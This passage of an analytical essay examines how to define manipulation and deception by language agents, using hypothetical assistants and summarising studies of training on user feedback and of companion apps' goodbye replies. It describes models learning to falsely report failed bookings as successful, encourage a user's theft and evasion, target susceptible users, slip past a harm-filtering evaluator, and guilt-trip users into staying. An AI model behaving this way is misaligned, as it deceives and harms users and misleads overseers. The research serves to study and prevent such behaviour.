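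A better reply is to accept the result. The 2021 definition describes a message, whatever kind of system sent it. Leo ends up with the same false belief and the same bill as he would if the assistant had planned everything. The label is also useful at this point, because the training procedure is about to reward the warning and make it more likely. Exploration is one way a system learns that manipulation is rewarded, so a developer who waits for consistent behaviour before using the word will notice the problem late.

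Carroll and colleagues treat random behaviour differently elsewhere in the same paper. To show that manipulation does not require an incentive, they point out that a system with random initial settings could, with extremely low probability, behave in "maximally manipulative" ways. They count random behaviour as manipulation here, though they hesitate to do so in the exploration case. This is not a flat contradiction, since they are mapping possible notions of manipulation, not defending one. But it suggests that intuitions about random behaviour are a poor basis for choosing a definition.

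The objection is right that a company needs to know whether a manipulative message was a fluke. Counting helps, since one false warning in ten thousand cancellations is very different from four thousand. But frequency is not the same as intent. An assistant might rarely send the warning, yet send it to every user who has mentioned a heart condition and to no one else. Another might send it constantly because it learned from sales scripts that contain it, even if the warning doesn't affect whether people stay.

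### Two formal definitions of intent

Kenton and colleagues were a little too pessimistic about defining intent mathematically. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner had published a formal account of intention in 2018, and Henry Ashton, one of Carroll's co-authors, has drawn on criminal law to propose definitions of intent for AI systems. Neither account requires an agent to be conscious.

As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account says roughly that an agent intends an action if:

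1. it performed the action;
2. it could have done something else;
3. the action was at least as good as any alternative in expected utility, according to the agent's own model of the world and its own utility function.

Expected utility is the average score that the agent predicts for an action. Ashton's most basic definition concerns results. A system intends a result through an action if:

1. it had alternatives;
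2. it can observe when the result occurs;
3. it foresees that the action will cause the result;
4. the result benefits it.

Suppose later in training the fitness assistant predicts that 5% of users will stay if it confirms the cancellation, 30% if it offers a discount, and 80% if it sends the warning. Staying scores 1, so the expected utilities are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.80. The assistant sends the warning. It had other options and chose the one with the highest expected utility, so it meets Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's conditions for intending the action. If it can check Leo's subscription, it also meets Ashton's conditions for intending him to stay, since it foresaw that result and gets a higher score from it.

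The conditions produce the verdict that Carroll and colleagues want in the exploration case. If the assistant still predicted that only 2% of users would stay after the warning, then the warning was not its best option and it did not foresee the result. Changing other details shows that intent and manipulation can occur separately:

| What happens | Intended, on both definitions? | Manipulative under the 2021 definition? |
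|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends the warning because it predicts the best score, and Leo stays | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant sends the warning at random, predicting a poor score, and Leo stays | No | Yes |
| The assistant cannot send the warning, so it offers a genuine discount as its best option, and Leo stays because he likes the price | Yes | No |
| The assistant sends the warning because it predicts the best score, and Leo cancels anyway | Yes | No |

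The genuine discount is the most important case here because honest persuasion is as deliberate as manipulation. A test for intent therefore cannot replace the three causes and could only be an additional requirement. In the last row, the assistant tried to manipulate Leo and failed. The 2021 definition has no category for such attempts, and intent is the natural way to define one, so something is lost here too by leaving intent out.

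The definitions also have problems. Suppose the assistant predicts 81% for the discount and 80% for the warning, and sends the warning. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's conditions, at least in this rough form, it did not intend to send the warning, because a better option was available. That seems wrong, since people often deliberately do things they think are second best. The case may be common, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, which gives a close second choice a good chance of appearing.

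A larger difficulty is that the example takes as given what the assistant predicts and values. Researchers can read such numbers off some systems, but a language model's picture of the world is implicit in its internal settings. Carroll and colleagues think that interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, may eventually help. They also warn that an AI system might use different concepts from people, so its planning would not look like planning to affect anyone's mind. The fitness assistant might have no concept of fear and represent only that certain sentences tend to come before a renewed subscription. The mathematical obstacle from 2021 looks smaller than it did, but it is still hard to find out what a particular system intends.

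Experiments on behaviour might avoid some of this. Zachary Kenton, the first author of the 2021 paper, later helped develop a way to identify agents, defined roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Carroll and colleagues suggest using the same idea to measure intent. If a system changes its behaviour to keep its influence over a person, planning is a likely explanation.

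For the fitness assistant, researchers could make the warning stop working, perhaps by showing every user a fact sheet that contradicts it. A model that was only imitating sales scripts should keep sending the warning, and one that sent it by chance should send it about as often as before. An assistant that was pursuing renewals should drop it and try another tactic, such as guilt. This is the best argument for investigating intent even if the definition leaves it out, because a developer who bans one tactic needs to know whether another will replace it. But if the assistant adapts only after more training, the experiment may reveal more about the training procedure than about the assistant that users are talking to.

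### Indifference to reasons

Klenk replaces intent with indifference, which is close to the recklessness that Baron kept. An indifferent manipulator picks whatever method works, whether or not it reveals reasons to the person. For example, a fraudster who poses as a parent's child in distress may not particularly want to create a false belief, and would use the truth if it brought in the money. Claudia Mills made a similar point in 1995, writing that a manipulator sees reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers."

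In Klenk's view, even Iago fits this description. Iago plans thoroughly, but he doesn't care whether Othello sees what there is reason to believe, as long as Othello does what Iago wants. Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it, a bullshitter speaks without concern for whether what he says is true.

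A definition based on indifference covers some cases that definitions based on an intention to trick people miss. Klenk describes a website owner who uses automated A/B testing, in which software shows different designs to different visitors and installs whichever produces more sales. The winning design may contain a manipulative trick that the owner has never noticed. The owner did not intend to trick anyone, but chose a method that selects designs for sales alone.

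For machines, Klenk asks what a message is for, since animals, automated systems and even simple tools can have goals in a functional sense. A video service's "watch next" button is manipulative if its purpose is to keep people watching and not to give them reasons to watch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies a 2022 version of Klenk's view as an account that requires the manipulator to have a certain mindset. Only the functional reading of Klenk's view competes directly with the 2021 definition.

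On the functional reading, purely accidental influence does not count as manipulation, which suits the exploration case. When the fitness assistant first sends the warning, nothing has selected the warning for its effect. After training has reinforced the warning because users stayed, its function is plausibly to keep subscribers. One could object that even the first warning has a function of a sort, because random trials are part of a procedure for finding whatever works. Klenk's criterion does not clearly settle this.

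He also acknowledges that it remains unclear exactly what revealing reasons involves and what would count as reliable evidence of indifference. He suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. For Leo, that reply might be a note about when his access ends and which training records he would lose. The false warning is very different, so the comparison would indicate manipulation. But someone has to produce the comparison reply, and anyone who could do that reliably for every conversation would already have solved much of the problem. A match would also be weak evidence against indifference, because an assistant optimized only for renewals would send the honest note whenever that was the best way to get a renewal.

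Klenk also sees a risk that all generative AI will count as manipulative, which would make the word useless for separating good uses from bad ones. The risk seems larger for systems that learn from human ratings than for systems that only predict text. Predicting the next word is not obviously an attempt to influence anyone, but training on ratings favours answers because people approve of them. Part of the function of a correct explanation of long division is then to win approval. One could reply that raters approve of the explanation because it gives good reasons, in which case whether it counts as manipulative depends on why they liked it.

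### Can a machine manipulate anyone?

Klenk's argument from the victim's side weakens the objection that only a being with a mind can manipulate. In his example, a video site's recommendations lead a person to more and more extreme political videos, until he believes a conspiracy theory. We can ask whether he was manipulated without deciding whether the recommender can manipulate. Klenk thinks the answer depends on how the belief came about, not on whether it is false. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how Iago gave it to him.

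The 2021 definition avoids some of the same dispute by applying "manipulative" to a communication rather than to the agent. It does not identify anyone to blame, but the people who built a machine can still be responsible even if no intent is attributed to the machine. Carroll and colleagues say that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, however unpredictable those systems become.

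The philosopher Jessica Pepp and her co-authors address this question in their 2022 chapter "Manipulative Machines". Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* presents their argument for general readers. On an intention-free approach, influencing someone in a way that bypasses their rational decision-making can be manipulation even if no one intended it. The Instagram algorithm can then count as manipulating people, but so, it seems, can influences that are not manipulative. In their counterexample, another person's influence suddenly gives a man called Daniel a strong desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. The influence bypasses his rational decision-making, yet the other person has not manipulated him.

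They see two ways out. One is to revise the intention-free approach so that it counts the algorithms as manipulative but not Daniel. The other is to admit that we don't really know what we mean when we say that machines manipulate us. They are optimistic about the first and develop it in the chapter.

The benefit clause is one such revision. Nothing suggests that Daniel's companion gained from his sudden desire, so a similar influence from a language agent would count as manipulation only if it served the agent's objective. But it is easy to change the counterexample so that it meets this condition. Suppose a travel assistant that scores a point for each booking mentions a beach town where a user once spent a summer with a former partner. The assistant has no information about that summer. Longing overwhelms the user, and he books at once, without thinking. He registered the message, his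 booking benefits the agent, and his deliberation was bypassed if Daniel's was. The message is therefore manipulative under the 2021 definition, although its effect was as accidental as the one on Daniel.

Under Cohen's cluster view, we could call the travel message only slightly manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen treats the intention to operate someone like a mechanism as one feature among several. The others include exploiting a person's psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, and having effects that the person does not want. The fitness assistant's warning has several of these features even if it has no intention behind it, while the travel message has fewer. This matches ordinary judgement fairly well, but anyone deciding whether to block a message still needs a cut-off.

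A more precise fix would add a causal condition to the benefit clause, so that a message counts only if the agent produced it, or training favoured it, because responses of that kind benefit the agent. This excludes the travel assistant's lucky remark and the first random warning to Leo, but includes the later warnings, once training has reinforced them. The condition requires a history of selection but no beliefs or intentions, much as biologists say that a moth's colouring is for camouflage without supposing that the moth planned it. However, a reviewer could no longer apply the definition just by looking at the message, the response and the objective. They would also have to find out why the system produced the message, which is often nearly as hard as finding out what it intended. For monitoring, it seems better to keep the 2021 wording, accept that it will catch some flukes, and investigate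 the cause once a message has been flagged.

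## When does a user's response benefit a language agent?

The 2021 definition leaves out intent, so only its benefit clause connects a user's response to the agent's objective. Kenton and colleagues included the clause to separate systematic manipulation, which the objective encourages, from manipulation that happens by error. They had already made this distinction for deception, where a false statement that does nothing for the agent's objective is an error. Errors have many causes, including chance, so designers may never eliminate them all. But designers choose the objective, and they may be able to change it so that it no longer rewards deceiving people.

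Definitions of manipulation between people usually don't require that the manipulator benefit, because it is often unclear what the manipulator gains. Critics have argued for two centuries about what Iago gains by ruining Othello. Biologists who study deceptive signals in animals have to estimate benefit from evolutionary fitness, which is hard to measure. Benefit is easier to determine for a language agent, because its designers often know its objective and can check whether a user's response raised the score.

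### Two ways of saying goodnight

Suppose Dana's assistant earns 1 point for every ten minutes that a user stays after saying goodnight. It can reply with "Sleep well" or with the plaintive message about needing company. Each user then either stays for twenty minutes or leaves at once.

| Reply | Chance that the user stays | Points if the user stays | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sleep well" | 10% | 2 | 0.2 |
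| Plaintive reply | 40% | 2 | 0.8 |

If the assistant starts by using each reply half the time, it averages 0.5 points. A typical training procedure makes replies that score above the average more likely and the others less likely. The plaintive reply scores 0.3 above the average, so training makes it more frequent until the assistant says little else.

Suppose the designers notice and subtract 3 points for each complaint. Three in ten people who get the plaintive reply complain, and nobody complains about "Sleep well". The expected reward of the plaintive reply falls to 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so training now strengthens "Sleep well". The plaintive reply still turns up occasionally. If Dana gets it, stays and doesn't complain, the assistant earns 2 points.

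Her response satisfies the benefit clause because it benefits the agent, even though the objective now discourages the reply. The same gap arose with Leo's random warning, because the clause refers to one person's response, while what an objective encourages depends on the average result of a reply. A reviewer who wants to know whether manipulation is systematic should therefore compare the expected rewards of the available replies as well as check what happened in one conversation.

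### Which objective?

Kenton and colleagues offer two ways to define benefit in cases of deception. One uses the training objective, so a response benefits the agent if it lowers the loss or raises the reward. The other uses a goal inferred from the agent's behaviour in situations unlike its training. It addresses the worry that a trained system may pursue its own goal, which matches the designers' objective during training but diverges from it elsewhere.

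Suppose an assistant learned from star ratings, and longer chats happened to get more stars in training. The company then deploys it on a banking website, where customers want to finish quickly. The assistant keeps prolonging conversations by inventing worries about people's accounts, and its ratings fall. If we define benefit by the training objective, the invented worries are errors, because a customer who stays longer and leaves one star does not benefit the assistant. The same customer does benefit it if we use the goal its behaviour suggests, which is to make conversations longer.

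Kenton and colleagues do not say whether the benefit clause in their definition of manipulation should refer to the training objective or to an inferred goal. Their reason for including the clause, that designers often have the objective function available, fits only the training objective. The inferred goal handles the banking case better, but finding it takes the kind of long investigation that a definition without intent was meant to avoid. It can also make the clause circular. If a reviewer sees an assistant frightening people into staying, and concludes from this alone that its goal is to make people stay, the clause will always be satisfied. It seems best to use the training objective by default, and an inferred goal only when there is other evidence for it, such as the assistant padding its answers when nobody is trying to leave.

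### Copying manipulation without gaining from it

A model trained only to predict text has a clear objective, but its loss depends only on text that already exists. A reader's later response can't change that loss, so it never benefits the model. Under the benefit clause, every guilt trip the model writes therefore counts as an error, which is an awkward result.

Carroll and colleagues object that we cannot identify where manipulation comes from by looking at the objective alone. They consider imitation the simplest way for a language model to become manipulative, and conclude that we must examine the whole training setup, including the data.

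Copying a guilt trip accurately lowers the loss, but that benefit comes from matching the text, while the clause concerns the *person's* response. The clause arguably still helps developers choose a repair. A pure text predictor never had a reward for keeping users, so a developer can't fix it by removing one and has to change the data or add a different kind of training.

However, this defence doesn't justify the distinction between systematic manipulation and error. A model trained on thousands of break-up scenes may produce a guilt trip whenever a conversation resembles one. This behaviour would be as regular as anything learned from reward, and the user is no better off for the model having gained nothing. Under the benefit clause, systematic manipulation learned from reward counts as manipulation, while systematic manipulation learned from training text counts as error.

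There is a possible exception. Kenton and colleagues describe question-answering systems whose designers score each answer against the world after the answer has changed it, so a self-fulfilling answer scores well. If a company kept retraining a text predictor on its users' replies, the model might in principle benefit from making those users more predictable. But ordinary next-word training doesn't score a guess by its effect on later text, so this would need an unusual setup.

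### When every satisfied user is a benefit

Many chat assistants are further trained using rewards based on people's approval, or on a second model's imitation of it. For these systems, the benefit clause excludes very little. A student who thanks the assistant for a correct explanation of long division benefits it, and so does a customer who is pleased to hear that his parcel is on its way. The definition therefore relies almost entirely on the bypassing, faulty-state and pressure clauses to separate manipulation from good service.

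The benefit clause also no longer separates manipulation from honest mistakes. Suppose an assistant misreads a timetable and tells a traveller that her cancelled train is running. Relieved, she gives the assistant a high rating before leaving for the station. She registered the message, and her false belief led her to give a rating that benefits the agent. The message is therefore manipulative under the 2021 definition, although most people would call it a mistake.

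Comparing expected rewards helps here too. If raters can check the timetable, false good news will score badly on average, and this one high rating is a fluke. If they can't check it, false good news may regularly score better than the truth, and training will produce more of it. Calling the pattern manipulation is then less strange, even though no single message looks like a trick. Carroll and colleagues mention a possible real case. Language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, perhaps because that tone persuaded their raters.

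### After training stops

In the examples so far, the assistant still receives reward while people use it. But companies often release a fixed version of a model. With a fixed model, nobody computes a reward during Dana's conversation, and the twenty minutes she spends on it don't change the model. Read literally, the benefit clause would then mean that nothing such a model writes counts as manipulation.

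Kenton and colleagues don't address this, but they can hardly have meant it, since it would exempt many of the systems that people talk to. The natural solution is to count a response as a benefit if training rewarded responses of that kind. A salesman who learned his patter on commission may keep using it after he moves to a fixed salary. He no longer earns anything when a customer gives in, but the patter still has the effect he learned it for. Similarly, training taught Dana's assistant to produce her extra minutes.

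This reading requires a judgement about which responses are of the same kind. Suppose paid raters rewarded answers that convinced them, and a user later believes a confident mistake by the model, which is no longer being trained. The user gives no rating but is convinced, as the raters were, and that seems close enough. It is less clear that following a bad recipe from the model would count, because the raters didn't cook the recipes they rated. The reading also makes the clause harder for outsiders to apply, because they would need to know how the company trained the model, which it may not publish.

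### Tracing a path through the person

Kenton and colleagues mention causal influence diagrams as a tool for working out in advance whether a system could gain by influencing someone. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes such a diagram as a network of shapes joined by arrows, with no loops. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the quantities it optimizes, and circles other things that matter. An arrow into a circle or diamond shows a possible effect, while an arrow into a square shows what information the agent has when it decides.

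Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the example of a system that recommends posts and optimizes for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, since people click on what interests them. They also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks:

posts → opinion → clicks

The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that make the user's clicks more predictable by changing their opinions. The path through "opinion" shows that such polarising posts could raise the agent's score. This possibility is called an instrumental control incentive, which means that the agent can affect its score through an intermediate variable, here the user's opinion.

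*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the idea by supposing that the agent could choose its effect on the opinion separately from all its other effects, and asking whether that choice would matter. For example, suppose the system shows someone an ordinary post about gardening, but this person has the opinions they would have had after a month of angry political posts. If those opinions make them more or less likely to click on the gardening post, then changing their opinions is itself a way to get clicks.

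In the diagram for Dana's assistant, a path runs from the reply to her guilt, then to the minutes she stays, and then to the reward. In the diagram for the pure text predictor, the guess affects both the loss and what a reader later believes, but the reader's belief does not affect the loss. This suggests a quick first check that Kenton and colleagues do not spell out. If the diagram of a system's training has no path through a person to the reward or loss, no user's response can satisfy the benefit clause, and there is no need to examine individual messages for it.

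An arrow in the diagram means only that one thing *may* depend on another. The reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues therefore treats the absence of a path as ruling out an instrumental goal, but does not treat a path as proof of one. Even a real incentive may have no effect, since the system may have had too little training to exploit it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* also shows that incentive and intent share the same graphical criteria, so the diagram alone cannot distinguish them.

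The path test also does not distinguish good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues note that a program that chooses maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless if it ignored that incentive. When Dana's assistant reminds her about the unsaved document, the path to the reward also runs through her mental state. A diagram could have separate circles for guilt and for well-founded beliefs, but the boundaries between mental states are hard to define. In 2023 Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that had applied these diagrams to language models.

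### Tampering with the feedback

If approval is the reward, the person giving it is part of the machinery that trains the agent. *Feedback tampering* means influencing the people whose feedback shapes the reward. It was one of two forms of manipulation that particularly concerned Kenton and colleagues, who describe it as an agent manipulating a human into giving it more positive feedback. (The other was an agent persuading a human gatekeeper to give it more freedom, such as access to the internet.)

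*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a small game in which the designers want an agent to collect diamonds, but its first reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The mistake is corrected if the agent passes the user. An agent that already collects rocks efficiently may therefore score more by walking around the user. A language agent could do something similar by talking the user out of a correction.

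Kenton and colleagues considered three technical remedies from research on reward tampering. According to *Causal Machine Learning*, these remove causal links so that the agent no longer has an instrumental control incentive to interfere. All three have drawbacks. One needs full Bayesian reasoning, which means tracking the probability of every hypothesis about what the user wants and updating them all with each piece of feedback. Another needs counterfactual reasoning, roughly a reliable estimate of the feedback the user would have given without the agent's interference. The third can limit the user's ability to correct a reward function that was wrong from the start. This is serious because wrong reward functions are the original problem.

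Kenton and colleagues also suggested a simpler remedy, which is to penalize manipulative language when training on human preferences. This could work only if the person judging the language isn't manipulated too, so perhaps someone other than the user should judge it. A rater who reads Dana's conversation the next morning will not feel guilty about going to bed, and may give the plaintive reply a lower rating.

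The rater is still a person whose opinion determines the reward, so the agent's reward now depends on influencing the rater instead of Dana. A confident falsehood can fool both of them, and the rater lacks facts that Dana has, such as whether she promised her sister a speech. Using a separate rater also has an odd consequence for the benefit clause, because the rater's response is now the one that benefits the agent. Dana's extra twenty minutes add nothing to its reward, so the same plaintive reply could count as an error when it works on her, unless it produces in her the kind of response that raters rewarded.

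### Training on thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when users supply the reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in most of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated the assistant's messages from 1 to 10. Recruiting real users would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

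After each round of conversations, the researchers treated the top sixteenth as if users had given a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had given a thumbs-down. Training then made the first group's replies more likely and the second group's less likely. About 128,000 opening situations covered four settings: therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

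Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, and users could not see the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the therapy setting, users who wanted permission for something harmful rated the assistant highly if it agreed. One user was a pharmacist with a gambling problem who was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained assistant called the plan clever and advised her how to avoid detection.

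All these cases meet the benefit clause because good ratings were the reward, so any distinction between them depends on the other clauses. The booking lie is manipulative under the 2021 definition because the user with no ticket has a false belief. In the political setting, the assistant learned to agree strongly with whatever the user already thought. A user who enjoys the agreement may have acquired no new faulty state, so the definition may not cover this case.

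Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave appropriate answers to nearly everyone else. Dana's assistant can also score higher by treating susceptible users differently. Suppose one user in fifty always stays after the plaintive reply and never complains, while the complaint penalty makes that reply a bad choice with the others. Saying "Sleep well" to everyone earns 0.2 points on average. Using the plaintive reply only on the susceptible users raises the average to 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.236. The gain is small, but training can still produce this behaviour, and auditors who sample ordinary users will find almost nothing wrong.

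Background notes helped the assistant find the susceptible users by describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In a follow-up, the only clue was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the assistant learned the harmful behaviour even faster. In another, the two groups started their conversations identically, and the assistant had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others, so it targeted gameable users, but not very accurately. Half of the users in these follow-ups were gameable, far more than 2%.

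Since the users were simulated, we cannot infer from the study how common such behaviour is in real products. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the settings were contrived. A real booking tool works most of the time, so an assistant has less to gain from learning to lie about it. But the study shows that an ordinary training method can produce these strategies without anyone asking for them. The researchers got similar results with models from another family, Gemma-2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

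It also tested something close to a separate evaluator, a second language model that read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful before training. This often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it started talking people out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The evaluating model could see the failed bookings, and its instructions described hiding errors as deceptive, yet it often missed this subtler tactic. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, was not very effective.

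A human rater might do better, and Williams and colleagues point out another advantage of separate raters. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can't learn to treat one gullible person differently and can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters.

The study offers some support for judging by reward rather than stated purpose. When the researchers asked one of the therapy models to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. A reviewer who trusted the written reasoning would have concluded that the assistant meant well, while the ratings showed what training had reinforced.

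### When the company gains

In commercial products, it may be clear that manipulation benefits someone but unclear whether it benefits the agent. Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, are an example. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app, and then sent a standard farewell. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted them by hand.

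Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. In some replies, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon or claimed to need them. In others, it hinted at something the user would miss or described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. That is what one would expect if commercial incentives matter, but comparing six apps cannot show that those incentives caused the difference.

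To test whether such replies keep people talking, the researchers built a chatbot and had 1,161 adults talk with it for fifteen minutes, say goodbye, and receive one of six prepared replies. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a plain goodbye, 42 seconds after a plea not to leave, and 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, while guilt and enjoyment did not. In a sample of those who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

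An angry reply still counts as engagement, so it could benefit an agent that earns a reward for each message. But if a user is angry because a chatbot pretended to grab her arm, her anger seems reasonable, so it is hard to call a faulty mental state. A chatbot's hint that it has one more thing to say fits the faulty-state clause if the chatbot has nothing more to say, since the user's curiosity then rests on a false belief.

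De Freitas and colleagues did not have the facts needed to tell whether any of this meets the benefit clause. The companies earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so most have a reason to want longer sessions. But the clause concerns benefit to the agent, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training that optimized the model, from developers' instructions or from side effects of fine-tuning.

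If training rewarded longer sessions, the clause applies. If a developer instructed the model to stop people leaving, the instruction is not part of the training objective, but the developer is manipulating users through a tool, and definitions that require intent can cover that. If the model learned clingy replies from romantic fiction and nobody noticed, the company benefits but the agent doesn't, so the reply counts as an error under the definition. The user sees the same words in all three cases. The experiment is an extreme example of this problem. The researchers inserted manipulative replies from real apps into the conversations, but their chatbot gained nothing when people stayed, so on a strict reading of the definition none of those replies was manipulative there.

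One could widen the clause to cover benefits to the agent *or the company that runs it*. This would include all three kinds of companion app, but it would also include almost anything that keeps a customer satisfied, a problem approval-trained models already cause. A narrower change would count the company's choice between versions of a model as part of its training. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about recommender systems, where repeated retraining and tuning may favour manipulative strategies that raise long-run profits, even if the system itself optimizes something short-term. If a company tries two versions of a companion and keeps the clingier one because its sessions are longer, it has selected for longer sessions. From then on, the copied guilt trip would count if it had influenced the company's choice, and would otherwise remain an error.

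If we measured benefit by the company's gain, we would also have to decide how far ahead to look. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people a short exchange with an imaginary app and asked, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the plea not to leave and 74 after the arm-grabbing. After the hint about one more thing it was 43, not significantly different from the neutral reply. People may not act on these stated intentions, but if they did, the more aggressive replies could drive customers away while lengthening their last conversations. An agent's objective usually specifies the period that counts. If the reward is minutes per session, Dana's extra twenty minutes benefit the assistant even if she deletes the app the next morning.

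## How does manipulation differ from deception?

Kenton and colleagues' definitions of deception and manipulation both start with a person registering something from the agent and responding in a way that benefits the agent. Neither definition requires intent or harm to the person, so a white lie that serves the agent's objective is deceptive even if the listener benefits from it.

The definitions differ in what else they require of the response. Under the deception definition, which Kenton and colleagues adapted from Searcy and Nowicki's work on animal signals, a message is deceptive if:

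1. the person registers something, Y, from the agent, which may include the withholding of a signal;
2. the person responds in a way that
   - (a) benefits the agent, and
   - (b) "is appropriate if Y means X";
3. X is not the case.

Y is what the agent writes or fails to write. X is what Y would have to mean for the person's response to make sense. Suppose a rail company's assistant writes "only two seats left" and a traveller buys a ticket at once. Her haste makes sense if only two seats are left, so that is X. If 140 seats are left, X is false and the assistant has deceived her.

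The deception definition therefore compares the response with the facts. The manipulation definition drops the false X and asks what caused the response.

| | Deceptive | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| What the person registers | Something from the agent, or its silence | Something from the agent |
| Who gains from the response | The agent | The agent |
| Test of the response | It would be appropriate if the message meant X | It results from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure |
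| Falsehood | X must be untrue | Not required |
| Intent | Not required | Not required |

### Four ways to sell a train ticket

Suppose the rail assistant earns 1 point for each ticket it sells. Joan is deciding whether to fly to Edinburgh or take the train. Whatever the assistant does, she buys a train ticket, so her response always benefits the assistant.

The assistant might falsely claim that only two seats are left. This claim is deceptive. It is also manipulative, because Joan buys as a result of a false belief, which is a faulty mental state.

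A language agent might tell Joan, who has asked it how to travel, about three recent plane crashes, all of them real. Joan is frightened and chooses the train. If her fear is out of proportion to the risk, the message is manipulative. Carroll and colleagues use a similar example to show that people can manipulate others by telling the truth. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception, whether the message is also deceptive depends on what it means. It is true if it means only that three planes crashed, but false if it means that flying is unusually dangerous. The definition does not specify which meaning counts, but the second seems more natural, since Joan asked how to travel and the bare fact that three planes crashed is not a sensible reason to avoid flying.

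Joan might also know and believe the accident statistics but still be unable to stop picturing the wreckage. In that case, it is hard to find a false belief that explains her choice. The message is still manipulative, because an emotion can be faulty even when the related beliefs are accurate.

Guilt works in a similar way. Suppose the assistant writes, truthfully, "You've asked me to compare eleven routes today and haven't booked any of them." Joan knows that the assistant is a program and that using its time doesn't burden anyone. She feels guilty anyway and buys a ticket. The message is manipulative because her guilt is misplaced.

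The assistant's message counts as deceptive only if X can be a claim like "Joan owes the assistant a booking", which is false but would make her purchase appropriate if it were true. But if X can be a claim about what people owe or deserve, nearly every misplaced emotion involves deception, and the definition of deception becomes much less useful. It seems better to limit X to ordinary matters of fact, which means the assistant has manipulated Joan without deceiving her.

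Finally, the assistant might know that engineering works will put passengers on a bus for half the journey. It confirms the time and the price but doesn't mention the bus, and Joan buys the ticket. Her purchase would be appropriate if the train ran all the way, but it doesn't. The omission is deceptive because the definition explicitly covers withholding. It is probably also manipulative if Joan bought the ticket because she wrongly believed she would be on a train throughout.

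### Misleading people with the truth

The plane crashes are one example of accurate information producing false beliefs. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that many such cases are manipulation rather than deception, even when the speaker wants the listener to form a false belief. In his view, deception gives a person false information to judge from, while manipulation interferes with how the person judges.

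One of Cohen's examples involves two neighbouring shops that both charge 3% more for paying by card. The first advertises a card surcharge. The second advertises a cash discount, and its owner correctly expects most people to conclude that his shop is cheaper. Both signs are accurate and equivalent, so Cohen concludes that the second owner manipulates his customers but doesn't deceive them. He takes the same view of a doctor who discloses so much accurate detail that the patient can't follow it, and of an advertisement that sets accurate claims to a cheerful jingle. *Deceiving versus manipulating*, a reply that proposes a different definition of deception, argues that such cases are even more common than Cohen suggests.

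Cohen counts even a literally true statement as false if competent listeners would normally take it to mean something false in that context. By this test, the crash stories are probably deceptive as an answer to someone choosing between a plane and a train. The discount sign is not deceptive, because a careful reader would not take it to mean the shop is cheaper.

The 2021 definition of deception does not distinguish bad information from bad reasoning about it. If the sign means "cheaper here", the customer responds appropriately by going to the second shop, but that shop is not cheaper. The sign is therefore deceptive if it means whatever the customer took it to mean, but not if it means what competent readers would take it to mean.

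This choice could matter a great deal for language agents, which can produce long, accurate text almost instantly. Suppose Joan asks whether she can get a refund, and the assistant replies with forty correct paragraphs about ticket conditions. She stops reading at the sixth, assumes she can, and buys the ticket. A competent and patient reader would have found the sentence that rules out refunds, but Joan has a false belief. The manipulation definition applies without anyone having to decide what the forty paragraphs meant.

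### What silence means

Searcy and Nowicki left withheld signals out of their definition of deception because researchers had mostly applied the idea of deceptive silence to cooperative situations, and animals that are fighting or choosing mates are not expected to cooperate. Kenton and colleagues restored withheld signals to the definition because they want AI systems and people to cooperate. That reason applies equally to manipulation, but their definition of manipulation does not mention withholding.

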